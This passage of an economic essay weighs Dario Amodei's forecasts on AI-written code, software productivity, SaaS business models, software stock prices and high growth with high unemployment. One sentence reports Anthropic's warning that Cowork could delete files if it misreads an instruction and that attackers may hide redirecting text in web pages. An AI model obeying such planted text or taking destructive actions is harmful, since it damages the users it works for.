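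But the week and a half doesn't include some earlier work. The Decoder reports that the team had already made prototypes and that Claude Code supplied much of the foundation. Anthropic's announcement, *Cowork* (2026), likewise describes the tool as built on the "very same foundations" as Claude Code. So the team was adding a friendlier interface to an existing product. At launch, Cowork was an unfinished preview that ran only on Macs, and the Windows version came about four weeks later.

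That is still very fast, but it isn't close to free. Four engineers who each cost $300,000 a year would cost about $35,000 for a week and a half, before computing costs. Anthropic also offers Cowork to all its paying subscribers, so it spreads the cost over many users, as software companies usually do. The example is good evidence that AI speeds up building software, but it provides little evidence about whether software for a handful of people will pay for itself.

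### The forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code

Amodei had made a more precise forecast in March 2025. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months (Kahn later recalled six to nine). In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. The first deadline was September 2025 at the latest, and the second was March 2026.

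Even at Anthropic, the forecast probably did not come true by its first deadline. A little over seven months after Amodei made it, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, put AI's share at about 50 percent of the code accepted into the company's shared codebase. The share was nearer 90 percent counting single-use scripts as well. Amodei had meanwhile told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said "on many teams". Redwood Research objected more to what Amodei told Benioff than to the missed deadline.

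By the second deadline the forecast looked much more accurate. In January 2026 Cherny said that AI had written all of his code for over two months, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) says its writer had saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but concludes that Amodei was wrong only in putting it too simply.

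The most careful company figure came later, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The true share may well be higher, because the company can't trace everything Claude writes, and some of the remaining code is files that other software generates automatically. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experiments.

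Other large technology companies are close behind. Google's share of new code generated by AI rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). At Snap, which makes Snapchat, the share is at least 65 percent, according to Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

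The share is lower among programmers in general. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they said agents wrote about 47 percent of their code unaided. That may be a little high, since the average shares for agент-written, AI-assisted and handwritten code add up to 112 percent. Only about 22 percent of developers let agents write more than four-fifths of their code. That figure was around 16 percent in Europe and the UK, half the figure in East Asia.

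These are people's own estimates. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, measured the share directly by training a program to recognise AI's style in code that 160,000 developers had published on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that nobody has a figure for the whole industry.

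| Date | Amodei's forecast | Anthropic | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 90% | About 50% of merged code that autumn | 50% of new code at Google that autumn |
| March 2026 | Perhaps "essentially all" | Some engineers write none by hand | 75% of new code at Google in April |
| Mid-2026 | No further date given | Over 80% of merged code in May | About 47% in the survey by JetBrains |

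Amodei was right about the direction of change, but his forecast was at least several months too early for his own company. If he meant all programmers, it had still not come true by the summer of 2026.

### What cheap code leaves expensive

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said a programmer would still have to specify some things even when AI wrote 90 percent of the code, including what the app is for, how it fits with other people's code and whether the design is secure. He expected AI to eventually take over these tasks, which he called "little islands."

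Someone also has to check the result. Anthropic reports that code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. The company now has Claude review every change as well. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website and missed the rest.

The Craft suite, a project to recreate well-known office and creative programs with AI, has produced a lot of code but little finished software. According to Malo and colleagues, its contributors produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public work in autumn 2026, for 12 applications modeled on products such as Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. At least 61 percent of the changes credited an AI as co-author. The project's roadmaps label all 12 applications as early versions, and the median rating is 50 percent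 ready for real work.

Agents do better on smaller programs. On Vibe Code Bench, where agents build web applications from a short description, nine recent models scored between 86 and 92 percent on tests of whether the features worked. But a booking system with one in ten features broken loses more than a tenth of its usefulness, and the benchmark doesn't test security or whether the application keeps running.

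Maintenance may even become more expensive. Malo and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues, who found that an initial gain in speed from AI came with a lasting rise in code complexity. Complex code is harder to change, so a team may later lose some of the time it saved.

Data and legal responsibility are easy to overlook because a software supplier usually deals with them. With a payroll program, for example, someone has to move the staff records into it, keep up with changes in tax law, and take responsibility if it underpays the tax authority. A company that has an agent write its own program has no supplier to hold to a contract when something goes wrong. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of a mistake that costs $500,000, the expected loss is $5,000 a year, or 25 times the price of a $200 program.

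Security is a similar risk. Cowork's announcement warns users that Claude could delete files if it misunderstands an instruction, and that attackers may try to redirect it with text hidden in web pages. The risk is greater for a clinic's patient database than for an app made for a single meeting, which holds little worth stealing.

Companies also have to pay for the computing that AI uses. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, by Microsoft researchers Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), warns that a large organisation can spend millions of dollars a year on tokens. It cites a Fortune report that the heaviest user at Meta used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens.

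The cost of a given task is falling quickly, though. Malo and colleagues found that the cheapest way to solve at least 60 percent of the tasks on one coding test cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later. A finished program also doesn't have to use AI when it runs, so its owner may pay for the tokens only once.

Amodei's "few cents" is plausible for the app he described. At $5 per million tokens, five cents buys at most 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words, which could be enough for a simple page where people type messages to each other. The price depends on the app being disposable, so that nobody needs to maintain it and its users can talk instead if it breaks. For software that people rely on, most of the costs beyond writing the code are also fixed, so spreading them over many users still lowers the cost per user.

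### How much more software programmers produce

If writing code were most of the work, programmers with AI should by now be finishing several times as much software. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, their median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

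There is good reason to distrust such estimates. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers did some tasks with AI and some without. They believed AI was speeding them up, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with it. In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for developers from the first trial and 4 percent less for new recruits, but both margins of error included no change.

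METR considers the second result unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed held back certain tasks for the same reason. Many also ran several agents at once, so it is hard to tell how long any one task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so the participants may not have been typical. The 19 percent slowdown is still widely quoted, but it was measured with tools that are now well over a year old.

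Larger studies follow developers in their ordinary jobs. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. They estimated that engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers run by typing commands, merged about 24 percent more pull requests (bundles of changes that a colleague reviews) than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted throughout the four-month study. These engineers already had other AI tools in their code editors, including one that could work as an agent, so the 24 percent measures only what the command-line agents added.

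The gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing finished software. In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's (2026) *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, those who had adopted every generation of AI tool saved 180 percent more changes to their code, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases, the versions that go to users. The economists think the human steps in between, such as reviewing the changes, slow the process.

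The 30 percent figure gives a rough idea of how far costs have fallen. If the same people put out 30 percent more releases, each release takes about 23 percent less of their time. That would justify a price cut of about a quarter, which would still leave most of the price in place. This estimate could understate the gain if each release now contains more, or overstate it if quality has dropped.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found an even weaker link between code and output. They used records from about 700 firms up to March 2026 and compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. Agents increased lines of code by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, but the number of finished tasks didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The tasks don't seem to have become bigger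 either. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes.

Demirer and colleagues found that developers have released more new apps since mid-2025 on most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but people's total use of new apps hasn't risen on any of them. This suggests that a shortage of code wasn't what kept people from using more apps. It doesn't refute Amodei, because an app for one meeting would never appear in a store, and the study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves.

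The apparent gain depends heavily on what researchers count. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig (2026) reviewed the research and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five. She concluded that AI can help programmers but that the evidence doesn't support any simple figure. Most of these results predate the models of autumn 2026, whose output may need less checking.

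### Programmers' jobs

Firms that adopt AI haven't clearly cut their programming staff. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in the total workforce. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent, so they could have missed a loss of one engineering job in ten. If finished output has barely risen, it isn't surprising that firms still need most of their engineers.

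Young programmers have done worse. Semafor cites a Stanford analysis in which employment of younger software developers had fallen 20 percent from its late-2022 peak. It also reports that Snap cut its planned headcount in the same month that AI's share of its code reached 65 percent. Malo and colleagues cite a 2026 study of job advertisements by Westby and colleagues that found a weaker market for junior software roles. They caution that advertisements also respond to general hiring conditions.

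Coding agents can't have started this decline, because it began more than two years before February 2025, when Claude still wrote only a few percent of the code even at Anthropic. The autocomplete tools of that period suggested code as a programmer typed, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that these tools raised releases by just 10 percent. Technology firms' over-hiring during the pandemic is a likelier cause of the early losses. Agents may well explain more of what has happened since.

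Experienced programmers also have an advantage in the work that remains. In the JetBrains survey, about a quarter of senior developers have agents write more than 80 percent of their code, a larger share than among juniors. An experienced programmer can tell an agent what to build and spot when it has gone wrong. Amodei said at Davos that engineers can "take a level up" in this way, but that it won't last forever. Anthropic expects that once Claude's code is as good as people's, they will stop writing code and review Claude's instead. Beginners would then have the same problem as junior lawyers, because today's reviewers learned to judge code by writing it.

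## The warning to subscription software companies

If AI makes software cheap to write, the companies that sell it have a problem. Many sell *software as a service* (SaaS), which means that customers pay a subscription to use a program over the internet. One of the largest is Salesforce, whose programs help businesses track their customers and sales. Salesforce (2026) reported on 2 December that subscriptions and support brought in $11.1 billion of its $11.6 billion in quarterly revenue.

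### How a SaaS company makes money

SaaS companies often charge for each user, or "seat". A customer with 1,000 staff using a program that costs $100 a month per seat pays $1.2 million a year. If hosting and support cost the supplier $20 per user a month, it has $960,000 left for developers, salespeople and profit. Writing the program costs the same however many people use it, so most of the revenue from an extra seat is profit. But if the customer cancels 300 seats, the supplier loses $360,000 a year in revenue and saves only $72,000 in hosting and support.

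Switching suppliers is also expensive for customers. If a rival charges $200,000 a year less, but moving records, retraining staff and reconnecting other systems would cost $500,000, the customer would need two and a half years to come out ahead, so it will probably stay. AI agents may make switching cheaper, because moving data and connecting programs are largely coding tasks. Established suppliers could then lose customers to each other even if no customer wrote its own software.

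### What Sorkin asked, and the answers

At the 5 May event, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked first Dimon and then Amodei how software companies would fare as AI advanced, according to Yahoo Finance's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns some software companies will 'completely go bust'* (2026). Press reports focused on Amodei's answer. Dimon's known position that spring was much more cautious. Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase CEO Dimon* quotes JPMorgan's annual shareholder letter: "we cannot predict the ultimate winners and losers in AI-related industries". Nothing in it suggests that he shared Amodei's forecast of bankruptcies.

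Amodei thought that complex software nobody else could write was ceasing to be a *moat*, a business term for whatever keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts SaaS Pivot as AI Coding Surges* reports that he said companies of any significant size have other moats and will have to rely on those. It was "very possible" for individual SaaS companies to "completely go bust", he said, "but it depends on the response". Some would see which of their moats were disappearing and do better than before, while others would be "blindsided". Business Chief's *Anthropic CEO: Firms Could ‘Go Bust’ Without AI Integration* quotes him as saying he didn't know what would happen to today's SaaS companies as a group.

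Yahoo Finance changed Amodei's "very possible" to "will" in its headline. Business Chief took him to mean that companies must integrate AI into their operations, which is narrower than his warning. A company could add a chatbot to every product and still fail if its only advantage was code that anyone can now produce.

He had given Bloomberg's Emily Chang a longer answer in an interview recorded on 30 April. In the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he guesses that the software industry will get "larger, not smaller", with "some big losers". He expects customer relationships and knowledge of a particular field to remain valuable. If what AI makes possible grows tenfold, he says, the established industry could easily grow by half. Companies that began with 40 percent of such a market would end up with 6 percent, even though their revenue had risen.

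This forecast is hard to test because Amodei names no companies and gives no date or number, and some firms fail in most growing industries anyway. His argument about which moats will last is more useful, and it applies differently to each way AI could take business from SaaS companies.

### Customers who build their own tools

Dimon gave an example from the weekend before the event, when he used Claude Code to look into asset swaps and the market for US government bonds. Lichtenberg reports that in 20 minutes it built a huge dashboard, which Dimon called "very accurate about what I wanted". A bank might otherwise have paid a supplier for something similar.

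A dashboard is among the easiest products to replace, however, because it only displays information that another system holds. If Dimon's has a mistake, someone can fix or discard the dashboard. A bank that replaced the system holding its customers' accounts would risk the records themselves and take on the checking, maintenance and liability that make homemade software expensive even when the code is nearly free.

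Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS wrote in April that the safest established companies were those that secure and manage corporate data, according to PYMNTS. The British investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, in *What happened to software stocks after the AI-driven “SaaSpocalypse”?* (2026), writes that companies are also protected by deep knowledge of how their customers operate and by regulation that makes a product hard to replace. If a regulator already accepts the records a program produces, a customer that built its own version would have to show that it met the same rules. The firm doesn't think a nice interface offers much protection.

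Large customers can most easily build their own software. JPMorgan's annual technology budget is close to $20 billion, according to Constellation Research, so it can afford to maintain whatever it builds. But a large customer may not need to build anything. If it pays $1.2 million a year and could credibly build and run a replacement for $800,000, it could demand a discount and stay. The supplier would keep the customer but lose revenue, and a count of cancelled contracts wouldn't show the loss.

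### Agents that use the software in people's place

The second threat is that a business will need fewer subscriptions if it employs fewer people because agents do some of their work. Investors call this "seat compression", and it could happen without any new software. Amodei's warning about jobs is therefore also a warning about SaaS revenue. A firm that halved its junior staff could halve the seats it bought for them, even if its agents used the same programs.

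A supplier could not easily make up for lost seats by raising prices. If it lost 30 percent of its seats, it would have to charge 43 percent more for each remaining seat to earn the same revenue, and if it lost half, it would have to double the price.

Suppliers can instead charge for how much customers use the software. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that agents will "use more tools than ever" because the number of people no longer limits demand, according to CNA's *Software stocks bounce back* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on, so he stands to gain if he is right. Still, an agent that searches sales records all night uses the system more than a person would, so a supplier that charges per search would earn more from it.

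Salesforce is moving in this direction. MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports that the company introduced prices for customers who reach its platform through outside AI tools. Use of the credits that customers spend on some of its AI services rose nearly 150 percent in three months. Without the starting amount, it is hard to say how much the increase matters to a company with more than $11 billion in quarterly revenue.

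Data and integration protect the supplier, because an agent still needs access to the records the supplier holds and the systems connected to them. But customers may resist paying extra for access to records about their own business. Usage charges also make the supplier's revenue less predictable, since customers can cut back in any month. Tauschek and Lang, in *Anthropic's "The Briefing"*, advise buyers to budget for usage now, because a budget based on seats can't cover what agents will cost.

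### AI companies that sell competing products

On the day Amodei gave his warning, Anthropic released about ten ready-made agents for finance tasks such as drafting credit memos, checking the identity of new clients and closing a company's monthly accounts. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic also made Claude generally available inside Excel, PowerPoint and Word. A bank that has Claude close its monthly accounts may no longer want a specialised program for the job.

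But many of these products depend on the companies they might displace. A bank that uses Claude in Excel still pays Microsoft for Excel. Moody's, the credit-rating firm, has put its platform inside Claude, with ratings and risk data on more than 600 million companies. Cheaper software development would not let Anthropic recreate that data. Moody's is taking a risk, though, because customers who see its data only through Claude may lose interest in its own software.

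Regulation and trust also help established suppliers. FIS, which makes software for banks, has built an agent on top of Claude for investigating financial crime, and Tauschek and Lang report that it is already running at two banks. Those banks get the new technology from a supplier that knows their rules. Peter Zaffino, the chief executive of the insurer AIG, said at the event that Claude was 88 percent as accurate as a human expert on insurance claims without any adaptation. But an insurer has to answer for the claims it gets wrong, so it may prefer a supplier that can help it catch those mistakes.

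Anthropic has a direct commercial interest in the warning, because it sells Claude to software companies and competes with them for customers. Technology companies are its largest group of business clients, ahead of finance, according to Business Chief. CNA reports that Salesforce is a customer and a major investor. Amodei gave his warning at an event promoting Anthropic's products, and a software company that took it seriously might well respond by buying more Claude. But he also has reasons not to frighten these companies too much, since they pay Anthropic and some own part of it.

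AI companies want some of the protection that SaaS companies have. Lichtenberg writes that they seek business contracts partly because customers find it hard to switch once AI is built deeply into their work. When Chang pointed out that a programmer can move from Claude to a rival in an afternoon, Amodei replied that Anthropic had never relied on customers being stuck and that model quality mattered most.

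### The fall in software shares

Investors were worried about software companies well before May. *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (هيربرت, 2026), a Financial Times article published in Arabic, reports that a sell-off early in the year sped up after Anthropic released tools for legal, sales and marketing work. In February, the launch of a legal add-on for Cowork set off selling that cut the value of technology shares by $285 billion within 24 hours, according to PYMNTS. Traders named the episode the "SaaSpocalypse".

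Shares fell sharply again after a draft blog post about Claude Mythos leaked. Fortune (2026) reports that the draft described unprecedented cybersecurity risks, and that software and financial companies fell the most. By 10 April, shares in the average software company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 27 percent below their level at the end of 2025. The index itself was never down more than 7 percent in the first nine months or so of the year. Anthropic's products were a large part of the reason for the fall in software shares, which its chief executive then discussed on stage.

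Hargreaves Lansdown found that company results were broadly fine during the fall, and that investors had changed their minds about profits several years away. Such a change can sharply lower a company's share price even before it loses any customers. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year and investors discount future profits at 8 percent a year. If they expect the profits to last forever, the company is worth $1.25 billion. If they come to think AI will end the profits after ten years, its value falls 46 percent, to $671 million.

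Prices then recovered quickly. CNA reports that a large fund of software shares, which had fallen 30 percent, rose nearly 42 percent from its April low by early June. That reversed nearly all of the loss, since a 30 percent fall takes a 43 percent rise to undo. Sunil (2026), in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, reported new highs for the year on 6 October.

The recovery was uneven, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's figures from that month. The last two columns give the price investors paid for each dollar of profit they expected over the coming year, for the median company in each group.

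| Type of software company | Share prices in 2026 | Price at start of year | Price in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Up 66% | $27 | $47 |
| Data and AI | Up 10% | $58 | $88 |
| Workplace and business apps | Down 6% | $20 | $17 |
| Technology giants | Down 11% | $26 | $20 |
| Consumer and internet | Down 30% | $38 | $16 |

The average software share was down less than 2 percent for the year, while the S&P 500 was up 13 percent. Across the group, investors were paying under $17 per dollar of expected profit, compared with nearly $27 in January and just over $17 at the April low. Higher profit forecasts explain much of the rebound, and investors are still doubtful about how long the profits will last.

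The pattern fits Amodei's argument about moats. The companies that did worst sell services AI can readily provide itself, such as designing images, building websites and helping with tax returns. But share prices support him only weakly, because they reflect what investors expect, and investors have been hearing this argument from Amodei and others all year.

### Salesforce and Palo Alto Networks

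Software companies' share prices diverged widely in 2026. By 26 November, shares in Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against hackers, had risen 89 percent for the year, according to هيربرت. Adobe, which makes design software, and Salesforce were both down more than 30 percent, and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had lost 58 percent.

Per-seat pricing doesn't fully explain the difference, because Palo Alto's sales of firewalls, which block unwanted network traffic, also depend partly on how many users a customer has. But AI gives Palo Alto's customers a reason to spend more, since models like Mythos are very good at finding security holes. CNA quotes the portfolio manager Doug Rogers, who expects Palo Alto to charge more as threats multiply. Salesforce, by contrast, has to persuade its customers that they still need as much of its software as before.

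In May, Bank of America analysts wrote that a structural shift "permanently impairs Salesforce's business model", but considered ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, "too entrenched" to challenge easily. The Spokesman-Review's *US software stocks rebound, seeking to loosen AI’s grip* reports both opinions. ServiceNow's shares were still down 39 percent at about that time, according to Business Chief.

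Salesforce's December results didn't look like those of an impaired business. Revenue was a company record, up 13 percent from a year earlier. Excluding Informatica, a data company Salesforce had bought, revenue still grew about 9 percent. Operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 21.3 to 22.8 percent, as reported in Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026).

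Net income fell 2.5 percent, but borrowing seems a better explanation than AI. Salesforce had spent $25 billion buying back its shares. According to AskTraders' *Salesforce Beats Q3 Estimates but Stock Plunges After Hours*, its long-term debt nearly quadrupled in nine months, and its quarterly interest bill rose from $67 million to $467 million. The buyback also reduced the number of shares, so earnings per share rose 13 percent that quarter even though net income fell.

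Investors cared more about the forecast. Salesforce expected slightly less revenue in the next quarter than analysts did, and its shares fell almost 10 percent after hours. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) also attributes the drop to the forecast. The shares had already lost 27 percent in 2026, so if the drop lasted, their loss for the year would be about 34 percent.

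Hargreaves Lansdown recommends watching *retention*, which compares what existing customers pay with what they paid a year earlier. A figure below 100 percent means cancellations and smaller contracts outweigh extra spending. Contracted revenue is a rougher guide because it includes new customers. At Salesforce, revenue under contract for the next 12 months was $33.6 billion, 14 percent more than a year earlier but almost unchanged from three months earlier.

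Salesforce expects growth in this measure, excluding currency movements, to slow from 15 percent to about 10 percent next quarter. Informatica accounts for about four of those five points, because the year-earlier figure will now include it too, so most of the slowdown is not a sign of the decline Bank of America described. Robin Washington, Salesforce's finance chief, said contracts are becoming a less reliable guide as more customers pay for what they use. If she is right, the move to usage pricing will also make it harder to tell from contracts alone whether customers are leaving.

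## Fast growth alongside 10 percent unemployment

If software becomes nearly free and offices need fewer juniors, firms could produce more with fewer people. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said, without giving a date, that he expected AI to bring very high growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) and "potentially" very high unemployment and inequality. In Chiang's transcript, he says growth of "five or 10%" alongside 10 percent unemployment is "not logically inconsistent at all", but that the combination has never happened.

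PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* also reports a "nightmare" scenario from the same interview, in which about 10 million Americans, 7 million of them in Silicon Valley, see growth of up to 50 percent while the rest of the country is left behind. In June, Amodei warned again, without giving figures, of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting".

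### Okun's law and its exceptions

Unemployment normally falls when an economy booms. The American economist Arthur Okun measured this regularity in 1962, and economists call it *Okun's law*. A rough version for the United States is:

change in unemployment rate = −0.5 × (output growth − trend growth)

Trend growth is the rate that keeps unemployment steady. It is above zero because the labour force usually grows and each worker produces a little more every year. US GDP has grown by about 3 percent a year on average since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* If that is the trend, growth of 5 percent should lower unemployment by one point a year. For unemployment to rise by six points in a year, output would have to shrink by 9 percent.

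High growth and high unemployment have coincided before. In 1983 the US economy grew by 4.6 percent while unemployment averaged 9.6 percent, and in the mid-1930s it grew by around 10 percent a year with unemployment much higher than in 1983. In both cases a slump had put people out of work, and the boom was bringing them back. South Africa grew by about 5 percent a year from 2005 to 2007 with more than a fifth of its workforce unemployed. Amodei's claim that the combination is new is right only if he means that unemployment would climb to 10 percent during a boom.

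A milder example is 1992, when the US economy grew by 3.5 percent yet average unemployment rose from 6.8 to 7.5 percent. The "Engels' pause", the decades of early industrial Britain when output per person rose but wages stagnated, is only a partial parallel because it concerns pay rather than unemployment. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the economist Robert Allen, who named the pause, thinks the United States and Britain have been in another one since the early 1970s.

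Okun's law doesn't rule out Amodei's scenario, because AI could raise the trend rate of growth. If output per worker rose so fast that the economy had to grow by 7.4 percent a year to keep unemployment steady, growth of 5 percent would raise unemployment by 1.2 points a year, from 4 to 10 percent in five years.

### How fast productivity would have to rise

A more direct calculation avoids Okun's rough coefficient. If unemployment rises from 4 to 10 percent and the labour force stays the same size, the share of the labour force with a job falls from 96 to 90 percent, so employment falls by about 6 percent. Output per worker then has to rise enough to offset that fall and also provide the growth. The table shows the yearly increase required.

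| Time for unemployment to reach 10 percent | If GDP grows 5% a year | If GDP grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 12.0% | 17.3% |
| Three and a half years (mid-2030) | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Five years | 6.4% | 11.4% |

Output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It grew by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau's rates are based on hours and the table's on workers, but the two are close as long as the working week stays about the same length.

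Even in the easiest case in the table, productivity would therefore have to grow about three times as fast as usual. After five years, each worker would produce 36 percent more, a gain that takes about 14 years at the usual rate. China and other countries catching up with richer ones have grown that fast for long periods, but they could adopt technology that already existed elsewhere.

Fast growth is the more demanding half of Amodei's scenario, and high unemployment with ordinary growth would require far less from AI. If GDP grew by only 2 percent a year, unemployment could still reach 10 percent in five years with productivity growth of 3.3 percent a year, about the US rate in 2024.

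### Who would buy the output?

In Amodei's scenario, firms replace some staff with AI, produce more, and keep what they used to pay in wages. Income moves from workers to the owners of capital such as data centres and AI companies. Economists track this with the *labour share*, the part of income paid to workers. In American businesses outside farming, it was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau's records begin in 1947. If output grew by 5 percent a year for five years while employment fell by a total of 6 percent and real pay per worker didn't change, the labour share would drop to about 39 percent.

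Someone still has to buy what the firms produce. Suppose a company pays $60 of every $100 it earns to its staff and $40 to its owners, and AI lets it cut the wages to $50. That shifts $10 from the staff to the owners. If the owners spend it on a holiday or a new data centre, total demand is unchanged. If they leave it in the bank and nobody borrows it, some other business loses $10 of sales.

Spending by owners and investors was already driving much of American growth in late 2026. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that higher-income households accounted for most of the growth in consumer spending, and that business spending on equipment rose at an annual rate of 21.8 percent. But such investment also creates jobs. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November as unemployment rate falls* (2026) reports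 that data centre construction nearly doubled in the year to October, which helped building firms and factories add almost 200,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026. Unemployment could reach 10 percent during an investment boom only if these jobs were too few, or too unlike office work, to absorb the people AI displaces.

One objection is that people who lose their wages spend less, which would end the boom. Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, and Alap Shah made this case in February 2026 in a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the memo, unemployment is 10.2 percent, almost the same as Amodei's figure, but share prices have fallen 38 percent and the economy is slumping. Dismissed professionals have stopped spending and may default on their mortgages. Citrini called the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that enriches the owners of computing power but never reaches ordinary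 consumers.

Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied that this requires owners to spend none of their gains. In practice, he argued, firms and their owners reinvest profits, pay them out, pay tax on them or spend them. AI would also lower prices, so everyone's money would buy more. He is right that profits don't disappear, but owners tend to spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, and they may need time to find worthwhile investments.

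This objection is stronger against a collapse of wages than against 10 percent unemployment. If 6 percent of workers lose their jobs and receive no benefits, and wages are 53 percent of output, workers lose income worth about 3.3 percent of output. If that income goes to owners, who spend or invest half of it, demand falls short by 1.7 percent of output. A gap of that size could cause a recession if it opened in one year, especially once shops and restaurants started laying people off too. It would be much easier to fill if it opened over five years of rapid growth.

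*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why competition would keep firms automating even if they could see their customers losing their incomes. Suppose a firm saves $70 by using AI to replace a worker who earns $100. She recovers $30 of her wage elsewhere and used to spend half her income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that dismissed her loses only $3.50 of those sales. Each firm therefore automates nearly twice as many tasks as would be best for all ten firms' profits. The basic model assumes that owners buy none of the industry's products, which is close to the assumption Flight rejects. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms still automate too much when owners do buy them.

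Weak demand might even speed up automation. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models a rapid adoption of AI in which firms adopt more AI to cut costs when falling sales reduce their profits, which lowers wages and sales again. Labour's share of income falls unless new tasks for people appear quickly enough, as they roughly have in the past.

Workers' savings also help pay for the boom's investment, including investment in AI, so automating too quickly could reduce the funding for further automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when the economy reaches "breakaway", the point at which savings from capital and AI income are enough to fund further automation. They also find that total wages can shrink because fewer people have jobs, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. That is closer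 to Amodei's scenario than a general fall in pay would be. But their model concerns the supply of savings and doesn't show whether anyone will buy the extra output.

### Why two economic models disagree so much

Economists' forecasts for AI range from almost no extra growth to explosive growth. Anthropic (2026) cites one paper from each end of the range in its June policy framework.

At the high end, Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), ask what happens if AI eventually learns to do every task people do. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do the tasks below a level that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. Every product needs both kinds of task, so work that only people can do becomes a bottleneck and pays well.

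This lasts until there are too few of those tasks to occupy everyone. Some people then have to compete with machines, and because any worker could end up doing such a task, everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns for it. In the model, this happens when:

share of tasks machines can do > K / (K + L)

K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, so the limit is 82 percent of tasks, and machines can already do 61 percent. Building more machines raises the limit. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation reduces the number of tasks only people can do, compared with how fast investment makes those tasks more valuable.

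They simulate four versions of this race:

| Scenario | Tasks machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady share of the remaining tasks each year, never all | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | All within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many at once, but some remain hard | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

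Growth is about 2 percent a year in the business-as-usual scenario and settles at 18 percent in the baseline AGI scenario, well above Amodei's upper figure. With the model's starting values, wages end up almost two-thirds below their initial level.

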